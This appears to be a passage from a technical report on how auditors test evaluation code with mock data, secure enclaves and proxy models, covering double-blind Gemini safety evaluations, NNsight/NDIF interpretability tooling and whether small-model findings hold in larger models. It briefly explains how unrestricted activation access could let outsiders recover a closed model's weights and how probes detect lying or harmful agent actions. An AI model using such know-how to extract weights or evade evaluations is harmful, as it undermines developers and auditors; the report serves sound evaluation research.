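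The second factor depends on the whole collection, so scores from a mock dataset may not match those from the real one. If one mock document in ten contains "influenza", the factor is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If one real document in 10,000 contains it, the factor is about 9.2, and the same article scores four times as high. An evaluator who used the mock data to choose a minimum score could get far too many documents in the real run.

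EleutherAI reports how well the search did on the private data. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of all documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

For RSV, 0.03% of 200,000 documents is about 60, and only about seven of those were relevant. The search also missed about four in ten of the relevant documents. EleutherAI thinks "subtilis" did better because people write it in fewer ways. An abbreviation can also mean several things. On the web, for example, "RSV" also refers to the Revised Standard Version of the Bible.

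The code ran and did what the evaluator intended, but keyword search was a poor method for two of the three agents. The evaluator could not have discovered this from mock data that copied only the structure of the documents. Anyone who received only the number of matches for RSV would have greatly overestimated how much the model could have learned about the virus.

EleutherAI could calculate precision and recall because the project already had a list of the relevant documents, which nobody would have in a real audit. EleutherAI therefore concludes that evaluators must measure how well their method works before they run it remotely. This is easier with training data than with patient records, because a lot of similar text is public. An evaluator could take 100,000 ordinary web pages, add fifty articles about RSV and count how many of the fifty the search finds. This collection would be a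 much better stand-in for this purpose than the mock data.

EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator. It suggests that a developer could also release a few of the documents so the evaluator can see what went wrong and improve the search.

### A trial run with Anthropic and the UK government

In the Dailymotion and EleutherAI projects, the owner of the data could read everything the auditors submitted. This does not work if the auditors have secrets too. A government that wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon may not want to show its questions to the company, and the company will not want to hand over the model's weights.

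One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there. Both sides check the fingerprint before they send in anything confidential, so they know what the software will do with it. Under this design, the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to break the protection, although researchers have found security flaws in earlier enclaves.

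OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither side used anything confidential, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's data.

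Both also had a mock version with made-up contents, on which a researcher could write the evaluation code. The code therefore ran on a mock model and then on GPT-2, a stand-in for Claude, but never on a Claude model. The pilot tested the auditing setup and produced no findings about Claude. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also do not report how GPT-2 answered the questions.

They report that, with everyone on a call, the participants needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run the evaluation. Sending the model and data to the enclave, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or about 4%. Beers and Toner give a much looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.

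Neither figure helps much in estimating how long a real audit would take. A large model takes far longer to transfer than GPT-2, and reviewers would want more than half an hour to read the code for a serious evaluation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also state that enclaves slow this type of chip by less than 5%, but they take that number from earlier work and did not measure it in the pilot.

The participants could also see exactly how GPT-2 is built. Those details are already public, but a company would probably want to keep some of them secret for its own model. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers show for secure websites.

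### Testing Gemini with secret prompts

Two years later, Google allowed the same kind of test on one of its own models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was about a year old by then, judging from the July 2025 date on Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025).

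The main reason for the secrecy was that a model can do well on a test if it has seen the questions in training. If evaluators send their prompts through a company's ordinary service, the company receives a copy. Even if it promises not to keep that copy, the prompts could end up in the training data by accident.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe two evaluations:

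- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

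**There is no public record of what the evaluators tested their code on before the real run.** In the general procedure, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to test code on, but this is optional. For a standard task, such as sending a prompt to a language model and getting text back, one side can instead tell the other which standard interface it uses. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not specify which option the evaluators chose, and neither do the announcements from Google and OpenMined.

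The evaluators had a good stand-in available in any case. Google sold access to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AILuminate includes practice prompts that are not secret. AVERI could have sent the practice prompts to the public version of the model, checked that its code handled the responses, and saved the reserve prompts for the enclave. No mock model would have come closer to the real one, although the public service might have treated some prompts differently, for example by filtering them before they reached the model.

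AVERI also had an advantage over most of the researchers in earlier sections, because its staff could read the real output. They decrypted the model's responses and judged them themselves, so they would have noticed if a formatting mistake had made the model reply with nonsense. An OpenSAFELY researcher who gets back a single average cannot catch mistakes this way.

None of the accounts gives scores. Google's announcement refers readers to the technical paper for the findings, but the paper only describes the method and the two tests. The public therefore knows that such an evaluation is possible, but not how safely the model behaved.

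The secrecy was also less complete than the term "double-blind" suggests. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code that may contain trade secrets. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not meet this condition because the software that runs Gemini contains proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted.

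The evaluators also relied on Google to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint, and could not fully rebuild the operating system from source to check it independently. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them. The paper has co-authors from AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute, but most of its authors work at Google or OpenMined, and Trask works at both.

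The arrangement protected the prompts well enough for the evaluators, but it did not prove that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Beers and Toner list substituting a different model as something that future setups could prevent. If a model is sold to the public, evaluators could roughly check for a substitution by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave model and the public one and comparing the answers.

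As in the Anthropic pilot, most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, and computing time was a minor issue. A good stand-in could reduce some of this work by helping the auditor find mistakes before submitting the code, so that the company has to review it fewer times.

### What a mock model could be

A mock table has a fairly clear form, but a mock model could be several things. OpenMined lets the owner choose. The reports on the Anthropic pilot say only that its mock model had made-up contents and the same interface as GPT-2.

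| Mock model | Does the code run? | Does it compute what the auditor intended? | Is it the right analysis for the target model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned outputs | Tests code that sends prompts and reads text | Tests the scoring | No evidence |
| Random weights | Also tests code that reads or changes activations | Allows a few simple checks | No evidence |
| A smaller working model | Tests most code, but layers and sizes differ | Tests most of it | Some evidence |
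| Public version of the target model | Tests code that sends prompts and reads text | Tests the whole evaluation, apart from any secret prompts | Strong evidence |

The simplest mock model uses **canned outputs**. It is a short program that returns a prewritten response to every prompt, which is enough to test whether the auditor's code can send prompts and save the answers. Scoring is also easy to test, because the auditor can write the responses. If three out of ten are harmful, the code should report that 30% are harmful.

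But the auditor has to guess how the target model will phrase its responses. Suppose the scoring code counts a response as a refusal only if it contains "I can't help", and counts every other response as harmful. If the target model refuses 90 out of 100 prompts but words 60 of those refusals as "I'm not able to assist", the code will report that 70% of the responses were harmful, when the true figure is 10%. Testing the code on mock data would not have revealed this error if all the canned refusals used the expected phrase.

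**Random weights** are more useful for experiments on a model's internals. The owner builds a model with the same layers as the target but sets its weights to random numbers. It produces gibberish, but its activations have the right shape, so the auditor can check whether the code reads the correct layer and whether it runs out of memory.

A few correctness checks work even with gibberish. If the auditor replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ and sets $\alpha$ to zero, the output should not change. In a model that reads text from left to right, changing the activations at the last word should not affect the predictions for earlier words. If either check fails, the code has a bug.

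A company may not want to provide such a model, because it would reveal how many layers the target has and how large they are. A full-size copy would also need as much computing power as the target. If the company offered a smaller one, code that refers to a particular layer might read from the wrong part of the real model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest that NNsight, which researchers already use to run experiments on models hosted elsewhere, could help auditors work without seeing the whole design.

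**A smaller working model** produces real text, including refusals, half-answers and misunderstandings that nobody would think to put in a list of canned outputs. Only this option of the four can both test an intervention and give some idea of whether it does anything interesting. It is also the most likely to mislead. If a small model fails to answer a set of questions about biological weapons, an auditor might conclude that the questions are too hard to be useful, even though the target model could answer them all.

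For a test like AVERI's, which only needs prompts and responses, the public version of the target is the best choice if one exists. If the company has not released the model, or the experiment needs activations, an auditor would do best to use both a random-weights model, to test the code that handles the target's layers, and a small working model, to test everything that depends on sensible text, instead.

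### The agreement with NIST

The US government may eventually recommend how to run such audits. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and later software to study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. The work will inform voluntary standards and best practices, including for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

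The announcement names no models or companies to be tested and sets no timetable. NIST was not one of the partners in the Gemini evaluations that Google announced five months later.

This work could usefully produce a standard for mock data. The standard could require the owner to include every column and category, reproduce where values are missing, and list the known differences from the private version, much as Raab and colleagues propose for synthetic data. For a mock model, the owner could state which of the forms above it takes and which parts of the real interface it leaves out. Auditors would still have to trust the owner's description, but they could hold the owner accountable for it if their code failed on the real model.

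## NNsight and NDIF: testing an experiment locally and running it on a large model

In a PySyft audit, the owner keeps the data or the model secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run the largest ones. In the usual 16-bit format, a model needs two bytes of memory per weight, or about 16 GB for Llama 3.1 8B (the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's model), 140 GB for the 70B version and 810 GB for the 405B version.

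This pushes researchers towards small models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In 2024, the median open model released was about ten times the size of the median model studied in the papers.

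The paper's remedy combines NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs researchers' NNsight code on them. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models. These models aren't recent, but they are far larger than most university groups can run.

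Anyone can use NNsight, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers need a US affiliation or collaborator to use NDIF. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service with a compatible design.

### How NNsight separates the experiment from the model

Researchers have traditionally inserted their own code into the code that runs the model. Whoever wants to repeat the experiment then has to run the model too. NNsight keeps the two apart. The researcher writes the experiment in a block that begins with a line like this:

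`with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):`

If the researcher leaves out `remote=True`, the block runs on their own computer. If they include it, NNsight sends the block to NDIF, which runs it on a hosted copy of the model and returns whatever the researcher marked with `.save()`. For a remote run, the researcher's computer downloads only the model's configuration, not its weights, and NNsight uses the configuration to build an empty version of the model with the right layers and sizes.

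In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight first recorded each operation in the block, without computing it, in an "intervention graph" of the experiment. The graph was connected to the model by "getters", which copied activations out of the model, and "setters", which put changed values back. When the block ended, NNsight either merged the graph with the model's own calculation and ran both, or converted the graph to text and sent it to NDIF.

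Later versions work differently. NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide to versions 0.5 and later written for AI coding agents, describes the new mechanism:

1. NNsight takes the code out of the block before Python can run it, and compiles it.
2. The code runs in a separate thread next to the model.
3. When the code reads a layer's output, it pauses until the model reaches that layer.
4. The code receives the real numbers and can change them. The model waits, then continues with the changed values.

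Because the code now works with real numbers, researchers can use ordinary `if` statements and loops. But they have to read the layers in the order the model runs them. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 stops with an error, because the model has already run layer 2.

NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, keeps this approach and the original paper's `remote=True` setting, so researchers can still switch from a laptop to NDIF by changing one argument.

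### Four levels of rehearsal

NDIF recommends developing a method locally on a small scale, then running the same code on a large model. A researcher can do this in four steps with NNsight's tools.

| Step | What the computer calculates | What the step can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shape check | Only the sizes and types of the numbers | Wrong layer names, layers that do not exist, vectors of the wrong length |
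| Small local model | Everything, on a different model | Most mistakes in the logic |
| One prompt on the target model | Everything, once | Problems with the server or the target |
| Full experiment | Everything | Rare inputs, total memory and time |

**The shape check** uses NNsight's `scan` command, which runs the model on "fake tensors". A tensor is an array of numbers. In GPT-2, each layer's output for a sentence of ten tokens (word fragments) has the shape 1 × 10 × 768, for one sentence, ten positions and 768 numbers at each position. PyTorch's *Fake tensor* (2023) explains that a fake tensor is like a real one except that it has no data. PyTorch can work out that multiplying a 10 × 768 array by a 768 × 50 array gives a 10 × 50 array without doing the multiplication.

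In the guide's example, the code tries to change position 10 of a short sentence during a scan. If the sentence has fewer than 11 positions, the scan stops with an error. However, an out-of-range position in a list may not cause an error, because PyTorch turns the list into a fake tensor, which has no values to compare with the sentence's length.

Scanning code with fake tensors is the closest equivalent of dummy data in interpretability research. Both test the form of the code, and neither contains any findings. A script that averages dummy data prints a meaningless number, but a fake tensor holds no values, so a scan can show only that the average would be a single number. A scan also cannot evaluate a condition such as "if any activation is above 5", so it cannot show which branch the code would take.

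One advantage of a scan over dummy data is that it uses the target model's own configuration and code, while dummy data is only as complete as the description it is based on. In an NDIF project diagram of the intended use, the researcher's computer simulates the steps of a trillion-weight model without any data and inserts the researcher's code between them.

**A small local model** produces real values, so it can expose mistakes that a scan cannot. The NNsight guide warns of one that is easy to make. A researcher saves a layer's output as `before`, sets the output to zero, and saves it again as `after`. Both names refer to the same memory, so `before` also contains zeros, and comparing the two suggests that the intervention had no effect. Printing `before` reveals the mistake, because a working layer does not output only zeros. Saving `before` as a copy prevents the problem.

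Small models also run quickly locally. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine only for models with about 3 billion weights or more, because communicating with the server takes roughly the same time whatever the model's size.

Running a single prompt on the target model can reveal problems that occur only on the server. For example, a researcher might create an empty list before the block and add activations to it inside the block. This works on a laptop, but with `remote=True`, the server fills its own copy of the list and the researcher's list stays empty. No error appears, and a loop over the results does nothing. The researcher has to create and save the list inside the block.

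An experiment may also work locally but fail remotely because it uses a forbidden operation. The 2024 paper describes a list of permitted operations that keeps users of the same model from interfering with each other. The remote functions of lmprobe, a tool for training probes through NNsight, have not been fully tested, according to lmprobe's *Remote Execution*.

Anything the code prints on the NDIF server comes back to the researcher as a log message, including activations. OpenSAFELY does not allow this, but NDIF can because the model's weights are public and there is nothing to protect. A researcher who suspects a mistake can print the numbers, correct the code and try again within minutes if the queue is short. Silent errors still occur, usually because nobody checked the numbers.

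### Three neurons in three models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate NNsight with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the central line of the code is:

`mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10`

Each layer of the model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. The MLP calculates 14,336 activations per position, known as neurons, and combines them into its output. In layer 16, the code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to a value of 10 at the last word of the prompt. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

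If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the MLP's output is

$$\sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a vector of weights that belongs to that neuron. Setting $a_i$ to 10 therefore adds $(10 - a_i)\,w_i$ to the output. Together, the three additions push the model towards "lie".

The code fails on GPT-2 because it looks for the layers under `model.layers`, and GPT-2 keeps them under `transformer.h`. If the researcher corrects the name, the code fails again because it uses a layer beyond the 12 in the smallest GPT-2. If the researcher switches to layer 6, the code fails a third time because it uses neuron 8929 and the MLP has only 3,072 neurons. Each failure forces the researcher to notice that the experiment refers to something specific to Llama 3.1 8B.

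**The code should run on Llama 3.1 70B.** It is in the same model family, so the names match. It has 80 layers and 28,672 neurons in each MLP, so layer 16 and all three neurons exist. A shape check and a short remote run would both succeed.

But neuron 394 in the 8B model is unrelated to neuron 394 in the 70B model. The order of the terms in the sum above doesn't matter, so swapping neurons 394 and 395 along with their weights would leave a model's behavior unchanged. The number is only a label, and the neuron it refers to learns a different role in each model. Layer 16 is also in a different part of the network, halfway through the 8B model but only a fifth of the way through the 70B one.

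The 70B model would probably continue the sentence much as it would have anyway, or produce something odd if 10 is an extreme value for those neurons. A researcher might then report that the larger model has no neurons that turn "truth" into "lie", although the code tested only three of its 2.3 million neurons, chosen effectively at random.

To avoid this, the researcher should reuse the method of finding the neurons, not the numbers from the smaller model. For example, the code could score every neuron in the 70B model by how much raising it favours "lie" over "truth", then test the highest-scoring ones. The larger model may not have such neurons, but that is a separate question about whether findings carry over.

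### What else changes between models

A proxy model also differs from its target in ways other than names and numbering. The table lists the differences that most often cause trouble, with the usual symptom of each and a way to prevent it.

| Difference | Usual symptom | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | None, if the layer exists | Give the layer as a fraction of the depth |
| Tokenisation | None | Have the code look up where a word is |
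| Chat format | None | Print the text at the position being read |
| Activation scale | None | Set strengths relative to normal values |
| Numerical precision | None | Compare probabilities as well as the top word |
| Memory | Error | Save only the activations that matter |
| Software version | Error or none | Print the shape of each tensor on the server |
| Arrangement on the server | Error or none | Reproduce a known result first |

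lmprobe lets researchers request the `"middle"` layer instead of giving a layer number. More generally, layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers is at the same relative depth as layer $\ell L'/L$ of a model with $L'$ layers. Layer 16 of the 8B model thus corresponds to layer 40 of the 70B model and layer 6 of GPT-2, though these layers may do different things.

Models split text into tokens (words and word fragments) in different ways, so the same word can be in position 3 in one model and position 5 in another. Code that uses a fixed position will then read or change the wrong word.

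Such mistakes are easy to miss even with a single model. Another example in the 2024 paper appears to contain one. It uses two sentences that end in "is located in the city of", one beginning with "The Colosseum" and the other with "The Louvre". The code copies an activation from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome.

The code gives the two positions as 5 and 6, but it also pads the shorter sentence on the left so that both sentences end at the same position. Their last six words are identical, so the tokens just before those words must also be at the same position, and one of the two numbers seems to be off by one. The paper still reports the expected answer, perhaps because the copied activation can also affect later words from the neighbouring position. Counting from the end would have avoided the problem, because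 the correct position is −7 in both sentences.

**Chat format.** Developers train chat models on text with special markers around each message, so the last position in a chat prompt may be a marker that opens the model's turn. In a base model's prompt, the last position is usually the last word. If a researcher develops a probe on a base model and then moves to a chat model, code that reads position −1 will still run, but it may read the activations at the marker instead of the last word.

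**Activation scale.** A value of 10 may be enormous in one model and ordinary in another. If a neuron's activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then 10 is 20 standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation is 4, it is only 2.5. The researcher can make the two interventions comparable by first measuring the neuron's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary text and then setting

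$$a_i = \mu_i + c\,\sigma_i$$

with the same $c$ in both models.

Large models usually run at lower numerical precision than small models on a laptop. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If two candidate words have scores of 10.01 and 10.03, both round to 10, and their order becomes arbitrary. A researcher who records only the top word could mistake an arbitrary change in that word for an effect of the intervention.

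**Memory.** Suppose a researcher saves the output of every layer for 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, using two bytes per number. For GPT-2, this takes

$$12 \times 768 \times 2 \times 100{,}000 \approx 1.8\text{ GB}.$$

Saving the vectors from every layer and position takes 131 GB for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Code that ran on the laptop will probably crash on the server or produce a download too large to use. Saving only the last position of each text reduces the total to 1.3 GB. If the researcher needs only a summary, such as the difference between two words' scores, the code can calculate it on the server and return one number per text.

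### When the software returns a different tensor

Software versions matter because a library update can change what a line of code does without causing an error. In the NNsight guide for versions 0.5 and later, a GPT-2 layer outputs a tuple whose first item is the activations, so researchers write `output[0]` to get them. In the documentation for version 0.8.4, the layer outputs the activation tensor itself. NNsight passes on whatever the model's code returns, so the change presumably came from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supplies that code.

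Consider this line:

`model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:, -1] = 0`

If `output` is a tuple, `output[0]` contains the activations for all the sentences, and the line sets the whole vector at the last token of every sentence to zero. If it is a plain tensor, `output[0]` contains only the first sentence's activations, and the line sets one number out of 768 to zero at every token of that sentence.

The line runs in both cases and would pass a shape check. If the researcher's laptop and the server had different versions of the library, it could behave differently in the local test and the full experiment. Printing the shape of `output[0]` on the server would reveal the problem, because it has three dimensions if `output` is a tuple and two if `output` is a plain tensor.

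Servers can also arrange a model's tensors differently, cutting them into slices because a large model does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU). If a server divided the 14,336 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP among four GPUs, each would have 3,584, and neuron 5490 would be number 1906 on the second GPU. Code that selected neuron 394 separately on each slice would select four different neurons, and only the one on the first GPU would be the model's neuron 394.

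NDIF prevents this by rejoining the slices before it applies the researcher's changes and dividing them again afterwards, so the researcher can use the same numbers as on a single machine.

NNsight can also run models through vLLM, software that companies use to serve many users quickly. In Hugging Face's version of Llama, each layer returns the running total of everything the layers have computed so far. In vLLM's version, each layer returns two tensors, its MLP's output and the earlier running total, which the next layer adds together. Both tensors have the same width as the full total, so a probe trained on that total will run on either one but give unreliable results.

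Some activations that code can read on a small local model may not be available on a fast server. One example is attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. Fast serving systems often combine several steps into one and never store these scores. *OrigaMI* (2026) presents a serving system with a special routine that makes them available without giving up the speed.

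*nnterp* (2025), a layer on top of NNsight, addresses several of these differences. It gives the parts of different models the same names and checks systematically that they behave as expected, while still running Hugging Face's original code. A researcher could then move an experiment from GPT-2 to Llama without rewriting it.

Common names have a drawback, however. They remove the first of the three errors that stopped the neuron experiment on GPT-2, so an experiment that referred to layer 5 and neuron 394 would then run on both models without an error. The checks establish that the code has found the right kind of part, but not that neuron 394 means anything in the new model.

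### Controls for silent errors

A good first step is to reproduce a published result. A researcher could run the neuron experiment unchanged on Llama 3.1 8B through NDIF. If the model answers "lie", the server, the software and the researcher's code probably all work for this kind of intervention. If it doesn't, the researcher can look for the problem before switching to a new model, which would make it harder to diagnose.

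It also helps to change one thing at a time. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single good GPU, so a researcher who has one can run the same prompts locally and on a server that hosts the same model, then compare the activations. They should match apart from small rounding differences, and any larger gap must come from the software or the server. The researcher switches to the 70B version only after this check. Going straight from GPT-2 on a laptop to the 70B model on NDIF changes the model, the tokenisation, the precision and the server all at once, which makes an unexpected result hard to explain.

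Random controls test whether an effect is specific to the chosen neurons. The researcher repeats the experiment with, say, 100 random sets of three neurons in the same layer, setting each to an equally extreme value. If none of them produces "lie", then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3% of such sets would, since

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05.$$

A set of neurons that does produce "lie" would then be unusual. On the 70B model, this control would have exposed the mistake with the neuron numbers, because neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 would have behaved like any random set.

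These controls depend on running the code on the target several times and looking at the results, which NDIF allows but most custodians of private data do not. None of them requires a particularly realistic proxy model.

### Closed models

NDIF cannot run closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini because it does not have their weights. Its FAQ notes that the companies' own services do not give users access to the models' internals.

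The companies routinely run such experiments themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for inspecting and modifying large models on a remote cluster. *OrigaMI* cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes investigations of the model's internals before its release. These examples show that remote access to a frontier model's activations is technically possible, but Anthropic's own staff did the work.

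The outside evaluators who tested Gemini in August 2026 only sent prompts and read responses. Neither they nor NDIF's users could run NNsight-style code on a closed frontier model. A company may have given selected auditors more access under a private agreement, but NDIF's FAQ would not cover such agreements.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer such access while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. But if a company installed NDIF's software and let outsiders save any value they liked, the outsiders could recover some of those weights. In the neuron experiment, the MLP's output is $\sum_i a_i w_i$. If a researcher sets one activation to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is $w_i$, that neuron's output weights. Repeating this for all 14,336 neurons would reveal all the output weights of that layer's MLP.

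The company would therefore have to restrict which interventions it allows or check results before releasing them, as OpenSAFELY does with patient data. Researchers could then no longer print activations freely or rerun code whenever something looked odd, so they would have to find far more of their mistakes on a proxy model. Even a shape check would reveal the names and sizes of the model's parts, so the company might offer only a few standard access points, such as the output of the middle layer. This would make code easier to transfer from an open model but would rule out experiments on individual neurons.

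## Whether results from small models hold in larger ones

After an experiment on a small model, a researcher can try to carry over the procedure (the code and its settings), the product (a trained probe, or a steering direction to add to the activations) or the finding (a claim about which parts of the model do what). One can carry over while another fails. In the "truth" and "lie" experiment, for instance, the method for finding neurons might work on Llama 3.1 70B even though the neuron numbers from the small model do not carry over.

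| | Example | Test on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Train a lie-detecting probe on the middle layer | Train a new probe there and score it on fresh examples |
| Product | The probe itself, or a steering direction | Compare it with one made in the larger model and with random ones |
| Finding | "These components copy the right name" | Find the matching components and intervene on them |

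Every test in the table needs access to the larger model's activations, which many researchers have lacked. The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most recent papers studied only weak models, but it covers practice only up to 2024. It took its papers from one review of the field, counted only the largest model in each, and filled in missing exam scores using those of similar models. Several studies from 2026 use much larger models, with hundreds of billions of weights.

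### Behaviours that the small model lacks

A proxy model is no use for studying an ability it lacks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They scored three sizes of the model on the MMLU exam, both by whether it produced the letter of the right answer and by whether it gave the text of the right answer a higher probability than the text of the other answers.

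| Model size | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing scores 25%. The 7B model had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with made-up questions that need no knowledge, where the model only has to choose the option containing a given word. Only the 70B model did better than chance on these questions.

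A researcher who piloted this study on the 7B model would have had working code but no effect to study. Adding the 1B model would not have helped, because the score by letter rose by one point between 1B and 7B, and extending that trend would have given a prediction of about 27% for the 70B model.

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, and that the skill is not especially hard. If so, a small model with different training might have the skill. Size is also a poor guide to ability across model generations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, a newer model with one thirty-fifth as many weights. A researcher should therefore measure whether a proxy of any size shows the behaviour before building anything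 on it.

The proxy may also show the behaviour too rarely. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models that can call software tools proposed a harmful action, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 2 of the 2,560 responses used to choose a layer, and both came from closely related requests.

Their probe nevertheless scored 97% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless responses. It classified both harmful responses correctly (100%) and about 94% of the harmless ones, so half of the score depended on two responses. A program that called everything harmless would have been right 99.9% of the time. Bonás and colleagues warn that their choice of layer for this model is less reliable than their choices for the others.

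### The same steps in different places

Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether methods from small models work on a large one, Chinchilla 70B. Earlier researchers had worked out how the 117-million-weight GPT-2 handles simple sentences, by tracing which components matter. Many of these components are attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components.

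The researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the right letter. Just 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To check this, they ran the model on two questions with different right answers and copied the activations of those 45 components from one run to the other. This recovered almost all of the model's performance, so the procedure also worked on a model about 600 times as large.

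Understanding what the components do was harder. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. They seemed to find the letter by its place in the list (first, second and so on). This explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, though it would have looked complete to someone who had tested only ordinary exam questions.

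*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) directly compared Pythia models of different sizes. These models were trained on the same data and come with saved copies from 154 points in training. One of the paper's four tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

For each model, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of connections that does at least 80% as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations in the rest of the model with ones from a misleading sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. If the output still favours Mary, the circuit contains most of what the model needs for the task.

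The models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, used much the same steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. In most tests, the components that Tigges and colleagues identified for a step explained over half of the measured effect.

But the details changed. Larger models generally had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. The smallest of these models did not use one type of head that the others used. Components also changed roles within a single model during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept answering correctly.

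The finding that some heads copy the remaining name therefore lasted, but the claim that head 6 of layer 4 does this was out of date before the model finished training. The more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to hold in a larger model.

These results are encouraging for proxies, but Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do. They warn that harder tasks may have more possible solutions, so models of different sizes might solve them differently. The largest model whose circuit they studied is about 17 times the size of the smallest, while going from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B is a 50-fold jump.

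They also found that "copy suppression" heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, have opposite effects in GPT-2 and Pythia. They hurt GPT-2's performance on this task because they lower the score of the right name, but help Pythia's because they lower the score of the wrong one. Someone who used GPT-2 as a proxy for Pythia would have found the right kind of component but wrongly concluded that it hurts performance.

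### Few neurons match, even between near-twins

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their "seed", which determines the random numbers a model's weights are set to before training. If these models had little in common, there would be little reason to expect models of different sizes to have more.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens through all five models and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs. For neuron $i$ in one model, they calculated

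$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m} \right),$$

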